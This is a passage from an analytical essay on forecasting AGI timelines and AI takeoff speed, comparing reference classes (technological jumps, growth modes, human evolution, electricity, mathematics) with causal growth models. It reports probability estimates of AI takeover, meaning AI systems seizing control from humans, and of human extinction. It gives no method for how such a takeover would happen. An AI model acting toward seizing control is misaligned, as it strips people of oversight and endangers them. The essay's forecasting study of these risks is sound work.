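A calendar year is a crude unit because the field of AI has grown, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far. He set *p* so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Judging by the number of papers, AI research had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year adds as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as 159 typical years without AGI, and the next 16 count as 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(159 + 300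 + 39), or 8%.

The faster growth adds failures as well as future chances, but the forecast still rises because the 300 imaginary trials, which represent initial scepticism, make up a smaller share of the total.

The third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train one AI system. Davidson treated about five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gave a probability of 7% if the largest training run by 2036 cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. He raised his central estimate to 15% after considering comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution. Some of these comparisons implied that serious attempts at AGI had begun only recently.

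He averaged over the definitions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists his probabilities for other dates as about 6% before 2030, 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the approach useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability could determine all the others. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the trials need not be real, since the formula only spreads probability over the total effort AGI might require. He also tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. After about fifty years of effort, its annual probabilities were within a factor of two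 of the simple version's. But that model also assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained.

#### How the forecast looks now

These probabilities are now mainly of historical interest. If AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, and the calendar-year formula will give a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the following ten years. The formula counts the last six years of that period simply as failures, even though AI systems matched superforecasters during them. METR's simple causal model, by contrast, has a median of late 2032 for the almost complete automation of AI research.

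Davidson listed the omission of such evidence as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI, but now it probably makes them too low. He meant the result as a prior that other evidence would update, and the update can be large. Raising the probability from 2.6% to 50% takes evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't.

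### How often technology jumps

A reference class for takeoff speed has to record how abruptly each change happened, as well as when. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) measured sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the strength of explosives.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a trend had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention has now taken it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it unmistakable.

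Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Neither of the two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rates in an image recognition contest, had a jump of even ten years, though the contest had only two earlier years of data.

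AI Impacts (2019) calls the 32% rate a loose upper bound because its researchers were looking for jumps and followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. We therefore can't conclude from this rate that AI has a 32% chance of such a jump.

This selection could have a large effect. Suppose that only 5% of all technological trends have had a large, robust jump, but a search of this kind is nine times as likely to pick up a trend that has. Jumps will then appear in (0.05 × 9)/(0.05 × 9 + 0.95), or 32%, of the sample. If the search is only three times as likely to pick up such trends, the same 32% implies a true rate of about 14%. A sample drawn from a general list of technologies would avoid most of this problem.

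The 32% covers jumps at any time in the period the researchers examined, which ranged from a few years for some trends to thousands of years for others. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. That rate is probably too low for modern technology, because the average includes long ancient periods with little progress and poor data.

Even the size of a jump depends on the curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

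Jumps may also be the wrong outcome to count for a takeoff forecast, because takeoff is an acceleration, which can happen without a jump. Grace notes that a jump is often the start of a faster trend. After the discovery of a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4, about 14 times as fast. After the invention of printing, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, which is 2.4 times as fast. Past accelerations, with data on how often they happened and how large they were, would be a better reference class for takeoff than jumps.

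### One class, two averages

When a reference class contains several estimates, the formula used to combine them can matter as much as the data. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. One class was the arrival of a species much more capable than those around it, and the outcome was the share of other species it drove extinct. This class gave a fifty-year extinction risk of 6.69% with one averaging method and 0.524% with another.

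The gap comes from how Freitas-Groff built the reference class. About half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out around the time humans arrived, so the rate is about 50% if only humans count as highly intelligent. If all eight great ape species count, the average falls to 50%/8, or 6.25%, because the other seven caused no known extinctions. If all 450 or so primates count, it is 0.11%. Freitas-Groff included all three figures, and did the same for other measures of extinction.

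The equally weighted arithmetic mean of these three figures is 18.8%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the 50%. To take the geometric mean, we convert the figures to odds of 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. The cube root of their product is 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%. Because the geometric mean depends on ratios, dividing by 450 instead of 8 lowers it considerably but barely changes the arithmetic mean. Across the whole class, with entries from zero to 67% and unequal weights, the two averages differ by a factor of almost 13. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the smallest nonzero value.

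These averages are the linear and logarithmic pools that economists use. The arithmetic mean suits this class better because the three figures correspond to different assumptions about whether AI would be like humans, a typical ape or a typical primate. The result then depends mostly on the weight given to the human case, and averaging can't determine what that weight should be.

The 17 entries in the class are also not independent. Fourteen come from the record of humans, and ten of those are another entry divided by a number of species or genera. A forecaster who treated all 17 as independent would be far too confident. The exact values of the two averages also deserve little weight, because more detailed calculations in the same document give 8.24% and 0.907%.

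Freitas-Groff's other classes disagree even more. Known extinction threats such as asteroids gave an arithmetic mean of 0.005%, while previous threatening inventions gave 3.94%. No invention has caused human extinction, so the second figure depends heavily on the prior. After ten harmless inventions, for example, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/12 (8.3%) chance of causing extinction. His prior, which adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, gives 0.5/11 (4.5%).

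### The case for many weak classes

When reference classes disagree, Luke Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several instead of defending a favourite, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything important they miss. For example, someone predicting how much they will enjoy a restaurant might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual taste in food. If they have just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, they should adjust the forecast, because none of those sources reflects the fruit's effect.

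Muehlhauser was responding to what he calls reference class tennis, in which each side of a dispute insists on its own class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had complained that everyone who takes the outside view chooses a different class and gets a different answer. For events with new underlying causes, he recommended reasoning about the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions. Robin Hanson replied that new theories are easy to invent and hard to check in unfamiliar situations, so forecasters should prefer categories that a community of researchers has already found useful.

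Using many reference classes answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint. If the classes give widely different answers, the combined forecast will be wide too, which reflects the uncertainty better than the precise answer from any one class. Freitas-Groff adds that the spread shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach an extreme conclusion. In his data, people who expect the worst must rely on the comparison with what humans did to other animals.

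In *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster David Manheim also recommends consulting many reference classes, but his examples show how hard it is to choose them. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68, or Kim's relatives, who died at 46, 70 and 82. Dictators of small countries seem more relevant. Dictators of small nuclear powers who remember what happened to Muammar Gaddafi seem even more relevant, but that class contains only Kim.

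One commenter pointed out that the number of possible reference classes is practically unlimited, and that people consider only those their experience brings to mind. Averaging over these classes does not remove that bias, so the forecaster should widen the final range.

### Causal assumptions inside a reference class

Manheim's main point is that every reference class depends on a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist choose different classes for Kim because they have different ideas about what kills dictators. Replying to a question about weights, Manheim argued that a good model matters more. For example, past prices of Tesla shares are a poor guide to next year's price. But if share prices move randomly from their current level, the size of their past fluctuations is useful, and the choice of comparison companies matters less. He expects that in difficult fields,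 combining causal understanding with reference classes will work better than improving the reference classes alone, but he offers no test of this.

A clearer example comes from the discontinuity study, where Grace explains that aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly that far. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, all those gains counted at once, and the record rose roughly fourfold. Intercontinental missiles later caused a similar jump, which someone watching rockets improve could have predicted. Whether AI belongs in a class with these cases depends on whether AI research has a comparable threshold, such as the point at which AI can do all of the research without human help. Forecasters need a causal model to judge this, because they cannot infer it from the frequency of past jumps.

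But knowing the cause does not guarantee an accurate forecast. For decades, clock speeds rose with every generation of chips, and an outside view would have extended the trend. Muehlhauser cites the end of the trend in about 2004 as a success for causal reasoning, since engineers understood that faster chips would produce too much heat. A researcher who later checked the industry's technical roadmaps reported in the comments that the industry had identified the obstacles well in advance and had the timing about right. But the industry warned only that progress might stall, and as late as 2005 its targets for clock speed were much too high.

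Davidson's method relies on a causal model as well. His reason for counting a 1% increase in total research as one trial comes from a standard equation for technological progress:

rate of progress = δ × *L* × *A*^φ

Here *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total research raises the level of technology by the same percentage. Davidson then assumed that each of these improvements has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Many causal models of takeoff use a similar equation, with AI doing some of the research.

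Davidson's research-based prior and one of those models will therefore tend to share errors, so combining them adds less than combining two independent sources. The calendar-year version doesn't use the equation, but it also doesn't account for the field's growth. Forecasters can limit the overlap by writing down the causal assumptions behind each class and including some classes, such as the mathematical conjectures, whose rates don't depend on the model's equations.

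## Which past events AI takeoff resembles

People who argue about the speed of takeoff usually point to a few famous changes, such as the spread of electricity, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of humans, rather than starting from a list of technologies. The speeds they infer range from weeks to decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of two long debates on the subject, parodies this habit with the argument that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. The serious comparisons conflict partly because some concern how fast a technology changes the economy and others concern how fast research advances.

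### Electricity and the internet

The slowest forecasts treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use in many ways. Steam power, electricity and the internet are earlier examples, and they took decades to change how most people work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call electricity normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

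Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories saw large productivity gains from it only in the 1920s. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines around the flow of work, which required new buildings and new habits. AI resembles electricity to the extent that hospitals, courts and firms also have to reorganise before they can use it well.

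The best argument for leaving AI out of the class is that electricity could not redesign the factory, whereas a capable enough AI could plan the reorganisation and carry out much of it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view among AI safety researchers that superintelligence, unlike electricity or the internet, would transform the world very soon after arriving. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. But this argument only removes very capable AI from the class, because people have to do the reorganising until such AI exists.

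AI companies are a special case because they can use their own product without waiting for customers or regulators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The companies chose these measures themselves, and heavy use doesn't prove that research sped up. Still, adoption inside these companies clearly takes months. The spread of electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to how fast AI research will go.

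### Farming, industry and long-run growth

Hanson's class contains much larger changes, which he calls shifts between growth modes. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming thus made growth about 280 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. If AI sped up growth by a similar factor, an economy that doubles every 15 years would instead double every three weeks to three months. Starting from today's growth of about 3% a year, the range is one to five months.

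The shifts to farming and to industry each took less time than the old economy needed to double once. This suggests that the next shift would take less than one doubling time of the current economy, which is about 20 years.

Hanson includes AI because it could remove the main limit on growth today, the supply of skilled workers. People take decades to raise and train, but factories could produce the hardware for AI workers quickly. The main problem is that the reference class has only two cases, and their ratios already differ by a factor of more than four. It also includes only events after which growth jumped, which excludes the telephone and the computer, so anyone who puts AI in it has already assumed that growth will jump.

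David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treated the same history as one continuous acceleration. In 2020 he fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *a* × *Y*^*B*

Here *Y* is world output and *a* is a constant. He estimated *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. If *B* is above zero and nothing disturbs the economy, output becomes infinite after 1/(*B* × current growth rate) years. At 3% growth that is about 61 years. Roodman's median date was much earlier, 2047, because the economy has recently grown more slowly than his curve implies. Output can't really become infinite, so the curve must fail eventually, but it could still describe the acceleration before that.

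With the exponent *B* at 0.55, output completes its first four-year doubling about five and a half years before it begins its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

The curve has a plausible explanation. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it if companies can use output to buy chips that run extra AI researchers. However, the output figures for premodern times are rough guesses, and the growth rate has not risen for half a century.

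Growth modes and Roodman's curve describe largely the same data, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as independent sources. But growth modes suggest that the final acceleration would be a jump to doubling in weeks, while Roodman's curve suggests a build-up over several years.

### When a causal story justifies leaving a class

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these comparisons on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson expected many people to contribute many inventions over decades, each making others possible, as happened with gears, steam engines and railways. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own discoveries would make it superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years, depending on the starting point.

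Yudkowsky made his argument about method most clearly in a later example about Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip had been doubling about every eighteen months. Suppose minds running a million times as fast as ours took over chip design. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect the next doubling to take another eighteen months. The old rate depended on human researchers, who would no longer be doing the work. This is the same reasoning as the Lucas critique in economics.

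The example justifies dropping the old rate but doesn't give a new one. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds, which would be right only if chip progress consisted entirely of thinking. If building and testing took half the time, infinitely fast thinkers would still need nine months. To estimate the new rate, a forecaster needs a causal model of the work besides thinking, and the estimate's accuracy depends on that model.

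Hanson distrusted such departures because new theories are hard to check. But he relied on a theory too, since he expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced far faster than brain copying, so that now looks unlikely. Many details of his forecast depend on brain copies coming first, but his growth modes don't.

A causal story is therefore a good reason to leave a reference class when it identifies what produced the old rate and there is evidence that this cause is changing. In 2008 Yudkowsky could identify a cause but had very little evidence that it was changing. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research now provide some evidence of this.

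### The evolution of human intelligence

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison has been the evolution of humans from ape ancestors. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first difference had no dramatic consequences, but the second was followed by language, mathematics and spaceships.

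The same summary derives a takeoff speed from this, though it calls the comparison forced. Humans and chimpanzees have been separate for about seven million years, or about 1.4% of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. AI research began in the 1950s, so the same share of its history is only about a year.

The strongest reason to include AI is that humans are good at things evolution never selected for. A brain that evolved to make hand axes and outwit rivals can also design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that some small changes in the design of a mind add many abilities at once, and that AI researchers could come across such a change.

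Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. Simple changes could have made apes much better at technology, but those changes would have brought them little advantage, so the potential went unused for a long time. AI companies constantly look for anything that makes their systems more useful, so he expects them to find such gains early and in small steps. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

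Both points can be true, because one case can show that a jump is possible without showing how likely it is. If every rate of jumps seemed equally likely beforehand, one jump in one case leaves a 90% range of 22% to 97% for that rate. Counting the step from monkeys to chimpanzees as a second case, without a jump, changes the range to 14% to 86%. These ranges are too wide to be much use in a forecast. Yudkowsky also chose the human case because of its outcome.

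AI's record so far gives the comparison limited support. Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems with million-dollar rewards, but can't do his video editor's job. Human abilities did not develop so unevenly. Yudkowsky could answer that researchers have not yet found a design that generalises as widely as the human brain.

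### Technologies that have worse versions first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) put AI in a broad class of ordinary technologies, which improve step by step. He argued that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the best one. A slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would still transform the world, and the economy would grow almost as fast as with the best version. He therefore expected the economy to accelerate visibly before the most powerful systems arrive.

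Chess programs, computers and ships all fit this pattern, and there are enough such technologies to estimate a base rate. AI Impacts' 32% rate of large jumps is probably an overestimate, but even that rate implies that most such technologies improve without one. AI also resembles these technologies because many well-funded groups compete to improve it.

Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denies that it has almost as much effect as the version that follows. For example, no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed.

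His example of a threshold is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.999 new ones, a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 10,000 generations. If the average is 1.001, the thousand will have grown to about 22 million. A 0.2% difference in the average determines whether the reaction dies out or grows, and self-improving AI could have a similar threshold.

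A nuclear chain reaction is limited evidence about the speed of AI takeoff. If each neutron leads to an average of 1.001 neutrons in the next generation, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A bomb explodes because it is well above the threshold and each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI models takes months to develop. Crossing the threshold would make runaway growth in AI possible, but the growth could be slow at first.

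The two also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. In a second conversation, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano maintained that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He attributed it to increased spending, since Go programs had been small projects until DeepMind put a large team on the problem, and technologies improve fastest when few people have worked on them before. If so, a sudden jump from a small investment is less likely in AI research, because companies already spend enormous sums on it.

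### The Christiano–Yudkowsky debate

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a commentary on Christiano's article, and the two then argued directly. Much of the published transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) concerns who has to justify a reference class. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano took smooth progress as the default and then only had to show that each exception might not apply to AI. He said someone could write the opposite essay, assuming sudden change and explaining away the smooth cases. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised gradualists without making predictions of his own.

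Both criticisms are fair. A default should come from cases collected under a fixed rule, and neither side had such a collection. Yudkowsky's causal story was hard to test because it allowed almost any course of events until shortly before the end.

Christiano also made a causal argument. He expected AI's contribution to research to grow until it matched the human contribution, and saw no reason for it to be growing vastly faster than human progress at that point. AI's impact would then take about a year to double, not weeks. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to twelve months. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore ends in a year of explosive progress, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about what would come before that year.

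Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment and an economy already changing quickly. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow institutions to keep AI out of most of the economy, so output would stay near its trend until superintelligence arrived. Christiano granted that his own assumptions allowed one route to a sudden takeoff, in which people refuse to use AI for research long after it becomes useful and then change their minds.

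Events so far partly support each of them. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually improve until they made programming much faster, and they did. But world output is still growing at about its usual rate, even though AI now does a substantial share of the research at leading companies.

The two did record probabilities for one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Christiano's Brier score was 0.85 and Yudkowsky's was 0.71 or better. The result favours Yudkowsky's view by about two to one, which would raise someone's confidence in it from 50% to 67%. But this is only one question, and both thought the event unlikely.

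### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

In November 2026, Patel used a much newer reference class, the fields that AI had recently transformed. His main case is mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems. The Olympiad gold followed in 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI's system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics in about two years.

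The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has automated proof, which is only part of mathematics, and has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel accepts this and argues that it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so they often value new theories more than solved problems. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and have made great progress with little new theory.

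He adds that many advances in AI come from persistently combining known ideas, which current systems do well. For example, researchers had identified the main ingredient of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before the transformer was published in 2017. One AI researcher told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

The most important objection is that a computer can completely verify a formal proof but not a research choice. In a reply that Patel discusses, Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without gaming them.

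Patel responds that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements have also carried over from one task to another. The transformer was built for translation but also worked for images, and reasoning methods developed on mathematics and simple code became useful in many other fields.

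This is a good answer to the claim that AI research can't be measured, but applying a measure can still take a lot of time and computing power. Suppose testing a promising idea at full scale takes a month on a large cluster of chips. One cluster can then test twelve ideas a year, even if AI proposes thousands. Mathematics has no comparable limit, since checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. Small experiments help, although a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

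The reference class is also biased by selection if it contains only fields that AI has transformed. A fair version would include driving, video editing and other work where people have tried AI for years with much slower results. The difference might be that work in the transformed fields is easier to check. If so, AI research belongs with mathematics only for the parts that are easy to check.

AI's progress in mathematics did not depend on a feedback loop, because proving theorems did little to improve the AI that proved them. This progress shows that AI can pass quickly from below human level to above it in a technical field, but not how much faster AI research would become afterwards.

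### The revisions of November 2026

Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. A new comparison caused much of this change, since he calls the rapid gains in mathematics a really important update. He also cites direct evidence about AI research, including METR's report on Anthropic.

Christiano's forecast also became much more urgent. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in lectures that month, he put the chance of takeover within three years at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

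Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and to METR's finding, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His account of the mechanism seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world a decade ago. In the 2021 debate, Christiano had already sketched a sequence in which research doubles in speed, doubles again six months later and keeps accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was at roughly the first of those doublings. Evidence about how far along the sequence we are therefore appears to have influenced him more than any new reference class.

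The new forecast is in tension with his old one. At 3% growth, world output rises by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the four-year doubling he predicted in 2018 would not have come first. This wouldn't be a complete surprise, since he had given a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. But it would mean that the ordinary technologies he used as a reference class had been a poor guide to the economy, even if AI research had accelerated step by step.

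The AI Futures Project changed its forecast using a causal model. Even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years and shows that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

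These revisions all draw on the same report about one company, so they are much less independent than they look. If the report's estimate is too high, the revisions are all wrong in the same direction. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread with posts from several years, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak at the time to help much with research. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, which may have been the same one-off gain from reasoning models.

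Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters updated months late, because the companies' earlier statements should already have prompted them to. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

### Which question each class answers

Most of the classes have too few cases to give a base rate, and each is informative about a different part of takeoff.

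| Class | Number of cases | What it can inform | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | A handful | Spread through the economy | Decades |
| Shifts of growth mode | 2 | Growth of output after the change | Doubling in weeks or months |
| Long-run growth | 1 series | Acceleration of output | Several years of build-up |
| Human evolution | 1 | Whether a small design change can add many abilities | A jump is possible |
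| Ordinary technologies | Dozens | Whether progress is gradual | Usually, but with exceptions |
| Fields transformed by AI | A few | AI's progress on checkable research | A few years from weak to expert |

Some of these comparisons seem to conflict only because they apply to different questions. AI research could speed up tenfold inside a few companies while hospitals and building firms changed slowly, and both electricity and mathematics would then have been useful comparisons. The classes also overlap, since electricity and steam power are part of the industrial growth that Hanson and Roodman measure, and some forecasters would also count them as ordinary technologies. Giving the six classes equal weight would therefore count industrial history several times.

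Only ordinary technologies provide enough cases for a usable rate, and that rate measures how often jumps occur, not how long an acceleration lasts. The more recent cases are more relevant to the speed of AI research, but they are few and were chosen after their outcomes were known. Under the shrinkage rule, a forecast based on any of these analogies should have a wide range.

People still disagree when they answer the same question. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Those are odds of about 1 to 4 and better than 1 to 1, so to reach Kokotajlo's position, Erdil would need evidence at least four times as likely if this outcome is coming as if it is not. The gap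 is far smaller than the one between weeks and decades, and both men thought that even a 20% chance justified serious preparation.

Such forecasters disagree partly about whether automating AI research would soon lead to AI that is better at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report has no bearing on this step. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data that AI researchers can't generate on their own computers. Patel thinks better learning methods would carry over to other fields, as the transformer did. Past technologies can't resolve this disagreement, because none of them automated the research that improved them.

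## Building a causal model of takeoff

A forecaster can also model how research produces better AI, assume that AI does the research, and calculate what follows. Most models of this kind adapt an equation that economists use for ordinary innovation. Davidson used a version of it to define a trial in his priors for AGI.

### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the equation as

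d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality, for example the amount of work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much progress extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

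growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If β is 1, for instance, each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the one before.

Full automation changes this because better software then adds researchers. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting this gives

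growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ−β), where *c* = *k*^λ

Doubling *A* now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if *r* = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

To find out how long this takes, let *g* be the growth rate at the moment of full automation, and measure *A* relative to its level at that moment. The solution is

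*A* = [1 − *g*(λ−β)*t*]^(−1/(λ−β))

If λ is larger than β, the bracket shrinks to zero and *A* becomes infinite after 1/(*g*(λ−β)) years. Suppose *g* is 1 per year, so that software initially doubles about every eight months. *A* becomes infinite after five years if λ−β is 0.2, and after two years if it is 0.5. If λ−β is −0.2, *A* stays finite and its growth rate falls to half the initial rate after five years. Software is then 32 times as good as at the start, compared with 148 times under a constant growth rate.

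Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates from three fields of AI research, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling of *A* speeds up growth by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as it is now.

That speed depends on λ and β separately, as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is unusual because models of this kind normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.5 and *r* were still 1.39, λ−β would be only 0.14 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months, so a forecaster who knows *r* exactly can still be wrong about the length of takeoff by years.

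### Why the infinite date is not a forecast

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) calculates that with these values and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinite speed after 19 months. It reaches ten times today's pace only two months earlier.

Like Roodman's curve for world output, the equation must fail before it reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. As software approaches these limits, *r* must fall below 1. Economists have tested the equation mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not hold at much higher rates.

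In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. It fit the past data well, but population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper.

The equation is more useful for finite milestones, such as the time until progress is ten times as fast. Even these times can be extremely long if λ−β is barely above zero. Li and colleagues show that if a forecaster thinks values close to zero are possible, the average time until the equation reaches infinity is itself infinite, even when growth is certain to accelerate. Someone who runs the model many times with different inputs should therefore report the median.

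Evidence of acceleration may also come late. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every new idea as it arrives and tests whether ideas are coming faster. If each idea improves software by 10% and λ−β is 0.39, their approximate formula implies that the observer needs about 29 ideas to distinguish acceleration from a steady rate with a 5% risk of error. By then, software would already be about 15 times as good. Real observers have much less information than this hypothetical one.

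### Estimating returns from past research

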